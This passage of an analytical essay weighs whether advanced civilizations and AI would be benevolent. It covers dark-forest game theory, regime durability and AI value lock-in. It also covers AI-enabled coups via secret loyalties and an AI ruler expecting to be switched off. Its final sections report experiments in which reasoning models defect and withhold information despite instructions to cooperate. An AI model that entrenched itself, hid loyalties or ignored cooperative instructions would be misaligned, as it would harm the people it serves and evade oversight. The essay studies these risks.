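The argument is weakest in its claim that collective defense works. Borisenko says Korhonen showed this, but Korhonen thought allies probably couldn't arrive in time to stop a surprise attack. He expected them to join forces against the attacker afterward, and cited simulations of human states in which peaceful but vigilant groups did better in the long run. The simulations are some evidence for collective defense, but not enough to estimate how rare hostile civilizations are.

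Borisenko expects the network to contact young civilizations like ours and advise them on how to survive, partly because a neglected one might become hostile. Borisenko also favors settling other planets, partly to leave fewer empty ones where hostile civilizations could evolve. Fear of hostile newcomers would therefore give the network's members a reason both to help the young civilizations they find and to limit how many others evolve.

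### The case for striking first

The opposing view is the "dark forest", named after Liu Cixin's novel. William Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* defends a version that doesn't assume aliens are cruel. A civilization has to survive to get anything else it wants. One that can outlive its own star might treat a danger a million years away much as we treat one a century away. It can't safely ignore a weaker neighbor, since technology can advance explosively within a few hundred years. The neighbor could also broadcast its location to somebody stronger, perhaps by accident.

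On Earth, rivals often learn to cooperate through tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move. Lane argues that this fails between strangers who can't interpret each other's actions, because a single misunderstanding can start an endless series of counterattacks. Tit-for-tat also requires repeated communication, which would reveal where each side lives. He doesn't expect empathy to help either, since it evolved among members of the same species. He concludes that an advanced civilization would hide itself and destroy potentially dangerous competitors. Even if only one civilization in the galaxy believed this, the others would be in danger.

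Kent shows how selection could have similar results without anyone reasoning this way. If predators find and destroy conspicuous civilizations, the survivors will be inconspicuous. Some will have been cautious and hidden on purpose, while others will have been lucky that they lacked the curiosity to explore. Even a civilization that only wants to be left alone might destroy a conspicuous neighbor that could attract predators to the area.

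Travel near the speed of light could make the fear worse. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers civilizations aboard ships so fast that a year outside passes in less than an hour on board. A century of weapons research elsewhere would take about four days of ship time. According to the paper, this is a strong motive for hiding, or for sending out probes to destroy rivals before they become dangerous.

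Benevolent civilizations might suffer most if they are the most likely to announce themselves. In the first example, if hunters killed four out of five of the benevolent survivors, the benevolent share would fall from 71% to 33%. If a coalition like Borisenko's killed half of the harmful survivors instead, the share would rise from 71% to 83%.

Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* usefully distinguishes fearing "Space Hitler" from thinking it rational to become him. One murderous civilization is a good reason for everybody to be careful. To show that every sensible civilization would be murderous, Lane must show that striking is safer than waiting, but he says far more about the dangers of waiting than about the dangers of striking. A civilization that fears attracting a stronger enemy should also fear that the enemy will notice its attack. On Korhonen's figures, an attacker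 faces an 18.5% chance of punishment, so a civilization would do better to wait if it thinks its neighbor has a 10% chance of ever attacking, while striking looks safer if it puts that chance at 30%. Neither side of the debate has data on which estimate is right.

Harvey Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) makes the problem of unseen observers precise. It considers a civilization that has found a neighbor and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The civilization can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby, and an unseen third party might attack it, help it or destroy the neighbor first. Ten of the 16 earlier treatments Dam examined assumed that the players were known.

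In one example, the neighbor is certain to attack in every step after the first, which is close to the strongest possible case for striking. If nobody else acts, striking gives the civilization an expected 2.63 steps of life out of three, while doing nothing gives 1.91. But striking is guaranteed to be better only if the civilization thinks the chance that a third party will act is at most 44.5%. With 200 later steps, that limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, striking might still be better, but that depends on what the third party would do, which the civilization cannot find out.

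The limit is below 50% for all three choices unless the civilization already knows that the alternatives would destroy it. Dam's result therefore undermines confident arguments for peace as well as for war. If the civilization knows its neighbor completely and assumes that no third party would help it, the limit for collaboration can approach 100%, while the limit for striking stays below 50%. However, a civilization that has just discovered its neighbor doesn't know it completely.

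Unseen observers may also be a reason for hope. As Dam recounts, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis warned in 2018 that two civilizations unable to communicate could fall into a war that neither wanted. Jebari and Asker replied in 2024 that finding one nearby civilization would suggest that there were many more, and that something was keeping them from attacking. If both sides reasoned this way, they could avoid war. But fear, distance or lack of interest might be keeping them from attacking, rather than compassion.

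### Cannon's case for decentralization

Cannon relies partly on harmful powers dying out, but in his essay on decentralization he also advises us to spread power until cooperation is necessary. He argues that the more complex an intelligence is, the harder its final goals are to predict, and that an agent that needs others' help to get resources has to plan for cooperation.

Cannon thinks powerful agents may not always become compassionate without this advice, so it may be necessary. He accepts that centralized power may be fragile, but replies that before it collapses it could do more damage than humanity can endure.

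Another objection is that breaking up a central power often leads to tribal warfare. Cannon answers that this is fragmentation, which can leave each tribe with a centralized power of its own, whereas he wants power spread throughout a system by design. The distinction is fair for a constitution or a computer network, but civilizations scattered across a galaxy look much more like fragments.

Cannon also considers the objection that agents with limited power can still behave badly. He replies that "morality is essentially cooperation", so whatever encourages cooperation encourages morality. This may be true of how equals treat each other. But merchants, insurers, shipbuilders and African suppliers cooperated across three continents for centuries to run the Atlantic slave trade, and their cooperation made it more efficient and therefore worse. Cannon could say that the traders failed to cooperate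 with the people they enslaved, but then morality needs a rule about whom to cooperate with, and mutual dependence doesn't provide one.

### When cooperation pays

Game theorists study this kind of dependence with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two powers meet repeatedly, and each time, each chooses to cooperate or attack. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. In a single meeting, a power always gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does.

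Now suppose each side cooperates until the other attacks, and then fights forever. Let *w* be how much each side values the next meeting compared with this one, which includes the chance that there will be a next meeting. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Attacking gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation pays at least as well if

3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*

so *w* must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6.

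This supports Cannon's central point that two entirely selfish powers can keep the peace if they expect to need each other for long enough. But peace is only one possible outcome, because if each expects the other to attack every time, attacking is always the best reply. Mistakes can also end the peace. If each meeting has a 1% chance of a misunderstanding that looks like an attack, this strategy keeps the peace for about 100 meetings on average. More forgiving strategies can last longer, though they are easier to exploit.

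The result changes if one side becomes so strong that it gets 4 from every round of fighting. It then does better by attacking, however much it cares about the future. If *w* is 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 30 to the stronger side, while attacking is worth 41. Cooperation becomes harder even before that point. If the stronger side gets 2 from each round of fighting, *w* must be at least 0.67 for cooperation to do as well as attacking. If it gets 3, even a power that valued the future as much as the present would gain nothing from peace.

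The weak therefore can't protect themselves through patience if a stronger power profits from fighting them. Cannon's remedy in *The Second War in Heaven* is to prevent a gap in power from opening. The gods raise each other's intelligence together instead of elevating a singleton above the rest. This would keep the payoffs balanced, but someone has to raise the others while the gap is still small, or do it out of kindness once the gap has grown.

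Outsiders are in a worse position because they aren't players in the game, and plundering them can make it easier for the two powers to keep the peace with each other. Suppose the powers can cooperate in plundering a third party that can't fight back, and this raises their reward from 3 to 4 each. If nothing else changes, they need to value the future at only 0.25 to keep cooperating.

According to the Christian Transhumanist Association's notes for its interview with Cannon, he believes that nobody can be a genuine friend who is incapable of being an enemy. This has some merit, because we trust a friend's good conduct more when they could have done otherwise. But people in a simulation can't be enemies of the simulators in any way that matters, so on this view they couldn't be friends either. Any kindness the simulators showed them would have to come from something other than friendship.

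It also matters whether the powers depend on each other through trade or through fear. *Warlike and Peaceful Societies* (Fog, 2017) proposes that humans evolved to respond to collective danger, so that they tend to become authoritarian and belligerent when they feel their group is threatened, and more tolerant and peaceful when they feel secure. This theory is about humans and may not hold for other minds. If it holds for our descendants, a balance of terror could keep them from destroying each other but make them less compassionate. Cannon would need decentralization in which each power depends on the others without fearing them.

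### The cosmic host

Even a power that dominates everyone it knows might have to consider stronger ones elsewhere. Bostrom's draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) calls these the "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be simulators, advanced civilizations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are so many ways it could. We may be in a simulation, the universe may be infinite, there may be other universes, or our own descendants may build part of the host.

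The members of the host might share norms, much as countries share the Geneva Conventions. They might all develop similar values as they mature, or begin with different values and find rules that suit everyone. They wouldn't have to meet, because each could work out how the others would probably respond to its choices and behave accordingly.

Bostrom thinks we would have prudential and moral reasons to follow such norms. The host might reward or punish us, directly or through something else we care about. Morality may also require some deference. For example, if the other passengers in a sleeping compartment all want the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open even if you are strong enough to get your way. The host would also know far more than we do about nearly everything, perhaps including ethics. He suggests that any superintelligence we build should be a good "cosmic citizen"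 that is cooperative, modest and respectful of the host's norms.

These norms need not be kind. They might reflect the preferences of the host's members in proportion to their power. Bostrom lists several ways to divide up influence, including one vote per person, one vote per joule of energy, and more votes for more powerful civilizations, and says we should not insist on the one that seems fairest to us. Most people alive today would have almost no say in a system that counted joules. He also considers a case in which the host might prefer that we lose control of our AIs. This could happen if most of its members were AIs with goals their makers had not intended, and such AIs generally ended up with the same goal.

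Cannon (2024) welcomes the paper in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* and argues that the host is God, even if Bostrom prefers another name. He finds close parallels with Mormon teaching, in which more intelligent beings establish laws that help others become like them. He also sees support for the Compassion Argument, whose conclusion he now limits to "non-singleton superintelligence".

The qualification matters because Bostrom allows that the host could be a single being. Cannon also reads too much into one passage. Bostrom says members of the host might care about what happens in places they don't control, either out of benevolence or because other members care, and that this could help them coordinate. Cannon restates this as a reason for God to act in ways we couldn't distinguish from compassion. But the coordination is between members of the host, who could agree on how to treat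 us without consulting us. One member might want us to behave in a certain way only because another is watching.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on LessWrong, makes the more general criticism that the idea needs better support for its assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens expand, and whether different minds come to think alike. Cannon himself says it would be unwise to assume that logic or evolution will produce cooperation without our help, and wants us to build the institutions for it.

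The host could still restrain a power that has no equals nearby. A superintelligence that had conquered Earth might spare us in case someone stronger would judge it. Bostrom had made a similar suggestion about simulators who fear that they are in a simulation themselves. But he now notes that some of the prudent reasons to behave well depend on uncertainty, and that a civilization might lose them as it learned more. Similarly, people who don't know what position they will hold in a society have a selfish reason to want fair rules, but those who end up at the top may lose that reason when they find out.

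## Whether an entrenched harmful power would fall

A power that fears nobody stronger might still fall for other reasons, and Lincoln Cannon trusts that harmful powers will. In *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must* (2013), he accepts that his argument from survival covers only what is probable. He thinks the limits on what an intelligence can want may be too weak to stop evil superintelligences from arising, "at least periodically if not persistently", and so we may always need technical defenses and an education in compassion.

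Cannon finds the same picture in Mormon scripture, which describes Christ and Satan as brothers whose war began before our world did. The war continues before and after the Millennium, the thousand years of Christ's reign. Brigham Young, the church's second president, taught that every earth has both a redeemer and a tempter. Good keeps a "general advantage" but never annihilates evil. Christ raises others to share what he has, while the evil contender tries to rise above everything else called God, in effect to become a singleton.

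The essay doesn't explain why such a god *must* fall. In 2010 Cannon doubted that a dystopian power could last if it was too inflexible to respond to the evolutionary pressures that had made humans more benevolent. But a singleton has no rivals, so it may not face those pressures. He has since become more worried. In *Blockchain Defenses Against the Singleton* (2024), he called singletons the greatest threat to humanity's future and predicted that they "will surely rise to unprecedented power". He also thought the US government almost certainly wouldn't give up power willingly, and a harmful power that likewise refused would fall only if something forced it out.

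### How long regimes and empires have lasted

Most dictatorships fall within a generation. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It counts a regime as over when the rules about who can lead the country change, so a regime survives its dictator's death if his circle stays in charge. Egypt's regime survived the assassination of Anwar Sadat because Hosni Mubarak, a fellow officer from his inner circle, took over. By this measure the median regime lasted 14 years, and the median for military regimes and those built around one man was 8. In a typical year about 13% of military regimes fell, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

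Countries often stay autocratic for longer than this, because one dictatorship replaces another. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) simulated 100,000 political regimes. Full autocracies lasted 84 years on average and full democracies 337, and fewer than 1% of the autocracies lasted more than 287 years. The gap supports Cannon's suspicion that centralized power is fragile. But some simulated democracies lasted over 1,400 years, far longer than modern democracy has existed, so these results depend on the future resembling the recent past.

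Empires have lasted longer, with an average of 220 years across the 41 ancient ones Samuel Arbesman analyzed, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, summarizes this result as an empire being as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. At that constant rate, an average of 220 years means a risk of a little under 0.5% each year. Individual rulers can show the same pattern. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, and that half ended within ten years.

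With more data, the pattern for states changed. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 pre-modern states and found that the risk of ending rises over a state's first 200 years and then levels off, which allows a few states to persist for millennia. A second database gave similar results. One of the researchers, the archaeologist Tim Kohler, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they bring it down. Older societies may recover more slowly. For example, the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024).

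To last forever, a power would need its risk of falling to shrink with age, and neither Arbesman nor Scheffer found that. One possible exception is a study, mentioned by Kemp, of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, meaning that the longer a dynasty had lasted, the longer it was likely to continue. But the sample is small, and all 22 dynasties ended.

### When a fall is certain

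Suppose a harmful regime has a 2% chance of falling every year, about the rate for modern monarchies. The chance that it lasts a century is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

and the chance that it lasts a thousand years is about one in 600 million. Given enough time, every such regime falls.

Now suppose the ruler makes himself slightly safer each year, so that the risk starts at 2% and shrinks by 3% a year, to 1.94%, then 1.88%, and so on. This is entrenchment, the process by which a power removes the causes that could end its rule. The risks for all future years now add up to only 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67, and the chance of never falling is roughly

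*e*^(−0.02/0.03) ≈ 0.51

so about half of these regimes last forever. Nearly all the danger comes early. About 53% survive the first century, and 97% of those never fall.

| Risk in the first year | How fast the risk shrinks | Share that last a century | Share that never fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Not at all | 13% | 0% |
| 2% | 1% a year | 28% | 13% |
| 2% | 3% a year | 53% | 51% |
| 2% | 5% a year | 67% | 67% |
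| 13% | 3% a year | 1% | 1% |

A regime as fragile as a typical military dictatorship would almost always fall before it could entrench itself, but one that started out as secure as a monarchy would have a good chance of lasting.

A fall is certain only if the yearly risks, added together, grow without limit. They do if the risk never drops below some fixed level. If the risk in the third row of the table stopped shrinking at one in a million per year, every regime would eventually fall, but half of those that got that far would last another 700,000 years. The wait can be even longer if the risk shrinks as a power law. If it is 2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, every regime eventually falls, but half of them survive for 600 trillion years. So even if Cannon is right that evil gods must fall, that may be no comfort to the people living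 under one.

Even a fragile power can do great damage before it falls, as Cannon conceded in 2021, so a quick fall might not be much comfort. Hitler was in power for only twelve years, and a superintelligence's collapse in its second year would not help if it had killed everyone in its first.

### What brings rulers down

Insiders have ended more regimes than revolutionaries have. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016. The most common endings were coups and changes that the rulers themselves guided. Whether AI would make harmful powers last longer depends on which of the usual causes of a regime's end it removes. An AI that rules for itself may remove more of them than a human ruler who uses AI.

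The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is the main weakness of totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life. On Econlib (2005), he pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that China relaxed its controls after Mao. He leaned toward the view that such regimes have been short-lived because of bad luck, not by nature. On Econlib (2010), he argued that the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power", and that Stalin would have held on by murdering a few million people.

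Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes must expose future leaders to the outside world to keep up with freer rivals, but that this exposure weakens the leaders' faith in the system. A world government would have no such rivals, so he fears it. He also fears any technology that solves the succession problem. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted that the estimate involved guesswork.

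John Alcorn, in a comment Caplan discusses in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, asked why the successors so often lost their nerve. If totalitarian rule regularly produces softer heirs, bad luck alone doesn't explain why these regimes got them. Self-interest is one plausible explanation. Stalin's lieutenants had spent years afraid he would kill them, so they had good reason to end the purges when he died. But North Korea's ruling family has passed power from father to son twice without becoming softer, so softer heirs are at most a tendency.

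An AI doesn't grow old, so an AI singleton would never face the problem of succession in its usual form. A human ruler could get part of this benefit. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that a regime could encode its ideology and objectives in an AI system that outlasts its leaders. But an AI that keeps improving itself has a succession problem too, because it has to make sure that each new version has the same goals as the old one.

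The soldiers and officials a dictator depends on can change sides. Tunisia's Zine Ben Ali fled in 2011 after weeks of protests, and some of the military and civilian elites who had supported him then helped move the country toward democracy. A ruler served by machines would depend on fewer people who could change sides, and the copies of an AI singleton might not have separate interests to divide them.

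Revolts usually succeed when the security forces refuse to shoot. In Leipzig in October 1989, some 70,000 East Germans marched, and the security forces let them. Armed machines could follow an order to fire that people might refuse, and Clare expects AI surveillance to help regimes suppress dissent, perhaps before anyone can organize a march.

*Defeat.* Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule. AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, but Clare thinks it unlikely that a single totalitarian power will dominate the world. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also considers the danger less likely than some other global catastrophes, though very uncertain. A singleton has no rival that could defeat it, at least on its own planet. One reader of Caplan's 2005 post saw a possible benefit in this, since a would-be world dictator could no longer use a foreign enemy to justify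 taking extraordinary powers, but a dictator who already had those powers wouldn't need to justify taking them.

Rulers get bad information when their officials hide bad news, as Mao's did. *The 1937 Trap*, by markatwood, describes the same habit under the late Soviet leadership, though it is a commentator's essay rather than a work of history. Cameras and sensors would let a ruler bypass frightened officials, but they wouldn't show him what his subjects would do if he lost control.

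*The cost of running an empire.* Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, think that administration brings empires down. In their model, an empire's territory grows each year at the rate

*r*(1 − *e*^(*αt*))

where *t* is the number of years since the empire was at its largest, *r* measures its drive to expand, and *α* is how fast the burden of running it grows. Before the peak, *t* is negative and the empire expands. Afterward the burden outweighs the drive, and it shrinks. They fitted this curve to 14 empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany. For Britain, *α* came to about 7% a year. The number of British colonial officers grew almost as fast, from about 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

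If Roman and colleagues are right, even very cheap AI clerks would only delay an empire's decline. When a burden grows by 7% a year, cutting it to a thousandth of its size delays the decline by about a century. But the model's equation makes every empire decline, and all 14 examples are powers that did. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some of the most sudden losses of territory as probable quirks of record-keeping. These included Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, which was real, because Brazil declared independence in 1822. Paperwork also seems an unlikely cause of the fall of Nazi Germany, which the Allied armies defeated.

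A human ruler with AI would still have to worry about rival countries, his own death if he couldn't prevent it, and whoever builds and maintains his machines. An AI singleton would have removed most of the causes on this list, and the main one left would be a change within itself.

### Could a machine keep the same values for a million years?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that it probably could. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and ask whether an institution run by such systems could pursue one set of values almost indefinitely. They call this "lock-in", and it has three parts:

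1. *Preserving the values.* A constitution leaves a lot open to interpretation. An institution could instead store an entire mind that holds the right values and ask it about each new situation. Digital error correction would keep the stored copy exact for millions or even billions of years, and with copies in many places, no local accident could destroy them all.
2. *Keeping the staff faithful.* Workers that learn from experience might slowly come to want something else. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier, well-tested state, have other AIs supervise them, or settle hard questions by starting up fresh copies of the original mind and letting them vote.
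3. *Stopping everyone else.* An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could build loyal AIs that far outnumbered everyone else. It would have to watch people closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution or leaving to settle space.

Most natural disasters wouldn't end it either. An asteroid or a supervolcano threatens civilization mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, but machines could use other sources of energy. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. A stronger alien civilization, the end of usable resources or a physical event affecting the whole universe would eventually stop it. The yearly risk in the earlier arithmetic could get extremely small, though never quite zero.

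Voting is a strong safeguard when copies of a mind fail independently. If each of 21 copies independently has a 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most have drifted is less than one in 700,000. The main weakness of these safeguards is that copies of the same mind are likely to have the same flaws. If an unusual situation misleads one copy, it may mislead all 21, and the vote is then no safer than a single opinion. The institution could give the copies different backgrounds, but that would help only with flaws that come from experience.

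The argument also assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if we keep building more powerful systems without learning how, AIs with unintended goals will probably end up in control. Failure at this step would then prevent a permanent human dictatorship by putting AIs in power instead.

If careful moral reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusions, a cruel institution that kept thinking about ethics would reform itself. But one that wanted to stay cruel could forbid the kinds of reasoning that might lead it to reform. It might then fall behind a more curious rival, but a singleton would have no rivals.

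A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post from the research group Forethought, raised the related objection that some powers will find ways to lock themselves in forever but will lose to those that can still change. This is a good reason to expect change while several powers compete, but a weak one once a single power has won.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is possible, but they say that perhaps almost no one would want an institution they couldn't later alter. The methods that make lock-in possible could also protect a democracy or a ban on terrible weapons, so lock-in is dangerous only if the values it preserves are bad or too rigid.

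### How someone might seize power with AI

A ruler has to win power before he can entrench it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to win it. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army and government later come to rely on. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to overpower everyone else.

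Coup plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Tom Davidson has estimated about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. We can't directly compare this with Caplan's 5%, because a coup in one country might not last long or lead to a world government.

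The proposed safeguards are meant to keep anyone from getting too far ahead. Companies would check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several groups, and governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing gives more people access to capabilities that could do catastrophic harm. But companies don't have to share with everyone, and giving access to a legislature, a court and a few independent auditors might be enough for a plot to be noticed.

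Secret loyalties also threaten a dictator who relies on machines he can't fully inspect, because he might find out too late that an engineer has made them obey someone else. Coups could therefore be as common in the early years of an AI dictatorship as in a military regime. This risk would shrink once the dictator learned to detect hidden loyalties, using the same audits that could have protected a democracy from him.

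Cannon has a similar worry about concentrated authority. He calls the US government in its current form "the world's juiciest target for superintelligence", because whoever captures a strong central power gets everything it controls. Giving a government more power to fight off an AI could make that government more valuable for an AI to take over.

### Falling and getting better

When a harmful power falls, another may replace it. In Kemp's dataset, the "end" of a state can be a complete collapse of its institutions, but also the Roman Republic becoming the Roman Empire or one Chinese dynasty succeeding another. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the autocracies that broke down after the Second World War were replaced by new autocracies. Iran's 1979 revolution removed the Shah and put clerics in charge.

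How a regime ends seems to affect whether democracy follows. Democracy followed less than one time in five when coups, uprisings, rebels or invaders removed the regime, but nearly three times in four when it lost an election or its own members changed the rules. Geddes and colleagues caution that force may not explain the difference, since countries where rulers leave peacefully may have had better prospects anyway. Of the eight countries that lost autocratic monarchies, only Nepal became a democracy as a result. The king there initially negotiated, but democracy still broke down for a time.

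Rulers with the most to lose are the least likely to negotiate. Among dictators whose regimes depended on them personally, 69% ended up in exile, in prison or dead after losing power, compared with 37% of those who led through a dominant party. Military officers who give up power can often return to their barracks, but an AI ruler would have no similar role to return to and could expect people to switch it off or change its goals. We might therefore have to remove it by force, if we could do so at all.

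Luke Kemp is more hopeful about what follows a collapse. In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer interviews him about his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which uses "Goliath" for a state that dominates people through violence. Kemp argues that Goliaths grow where rulers can seize and store resources, monopolize weapons and keep people from leaving. Inequality then rises, leaders focus on keeping power, and a rebellion or natural disaster brings down the state. The elites suffer, but ordinary people often do better. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, people were about eight centimeters shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and those around the Mediterranean started growing taller again after the empire declined. In Somalia, almost every measure of quality of life improved in the decade after the government fell in 1991.

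This is a useful correction to histories that rely on what elites left behind, though Somalia is a difficult example because famine killed some 200,000 people or more soon after its government fell. Kemp also finds that Goliaths kept coming back, stronger and better organized. He thinks a modern collapse could be far worse than an ancient one because people now depend on a single global system. Roman farmers knew how to grow food without Rome, but if machines had run every farm for two centuries, people freed by the fall of the power controlling those machines might starve.

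Kemp fears a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithms crush democracy and freedom. His three conditions help explain why it could last. A few companies or governments might control the most important resources and weapons, and surveillance could make it nearly impossible to leave. Earlier Goliaths had the same advantages to a lesser degree and still fell, but their subjects could sometimes escape to territory beyond the ruler's reach. A power that controlled the whole planet and access to space would leave its subjects nowhere to go.

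The endless contest that Cannon describes could end if an evil power entrenched itself. If evil powers keep rising and each has a 1% chance of making its rule permanent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% among the first hundred and 95% among the first three hundred. Good powers could prevent this by entrenching themselves first, but if they did so by becoming a singleton, they would be the kind of power that Cannon most fears. They could instead keep power spread out and stop each new rival early, as his call for "perpetual diligence" suggests, but they would have to succeed every time.

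## How AI models behave as they grow more capable

Researchers can't observe an entrenched superintelligence, but they can test how current AI models treat others, and developers release more capable models every few months. If intelligence tends to bring kindness, the smarter models should treat others better.

More capable AI models often behave better, but developers train them to. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of human writing. Its developer then trains it further, for example by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. If a developer spends more on this second stage for each more capable model, capability and good behavior will rise together even if capability doesn't improve behavior, much as shoe size and reading ability rise together in children. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, think this training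 largely explains why today's more capable models agree better with human moral intuitions. They add that a capable model without such training doesn't behave as well.

The same problem affects evidence that models behave worse as they grow more capable. If a new model is more selfish than the last one, the cause may be how its developer trained it to solve problems. A weak model may look honest only because it isn't competent enough to cheat. We can therefore learn little about the effect of intelligence from a difference between two models unless we know what else changed.

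### Does reasoning make models selfish?

One way around the problem is to vary how long the same model thinks. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a public goods game. Each of four players either keeps some points or puts them into a common pot, which the game doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only half of what they put in, so each does better by keeping the points, but all four do better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

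GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 games when it answered immediately, but in 33 when it had to work through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by about 58%.

The steps themselves might explain the drop, but training can't, because the model was the same throughout. GPT-4o wrote its own list, and in Li and Shirado's example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A list that ended with a question about fairness might have had a different effect.

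They also compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which developers design to think at length before answering.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning version | Games with a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | o1 | 96% → 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | R1 | 23% → 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Same model, extended thinking | 99% → 93% |

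Three of the four fell to 20% or below. Claude barely changed, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model much less cooperative. DeepSeek's ordinary model was already fairly selfish, which suggests that the developer matters at least as much as reasoning.

The selfish models earned little when they played only with each other. Over ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by exploiting their contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less. Railton made the same point about people, that exploiting a cooperative community is easier than building one.

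*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members couldn't. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as humans in an earlier version of the experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4.

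The paper's title attributes corruption to reasoning, but one of the paper's results points the other way. OpenAI's o3-mini has settings for how much it reasons, and it contributed 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is weak evidence that reasoning increases contributions, because the high setting had only one run, in which contributions varied widely. Still, if reasoning corrupted the model, we would expect contributions to fall as it reasoned more.

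Keeping tokens in a game is also a mild vice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the models what to aim for, and a model that takes the game for an economics problem will give the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing. A model that gives this answer may still be generous in other situations.

That excuse doesn't apply in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), where ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed. The copies lost nothing by sharing it, and all had instructions to maximize the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of what was possible, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%.

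To test whether o3 was unable or unwilling to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered all of o3's requests, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the job. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. A small bonus for sharing information improved the performance of models that had been withholding it. Although these models had been instructed to cooperate, they behaved like Kant's shopkeeper, who is fair when it is good for business.

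This is harder to interpret because o3-mini answered about 95% of requests in ordinary play, yet its group's output fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when a program made the requests. If o3-mini tended to withhold information, it should have done so in both cases, so the automatic requests may have changed its behavior in some other way.

Across the eight models tested, capability hardly predicted the group's success (the correlation was 0.16). But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment shows that a smarter model doesn't always cooperate better, but it doesn't rule out a tendency in either direction.

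### The developer matters more than the size

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a larger comparison, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 standard games. The models were about equally good at games that reward coordination or thinking several moves ahead. But in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Humans who play the prisoner's dilemma once cooperate about 37% of the time.

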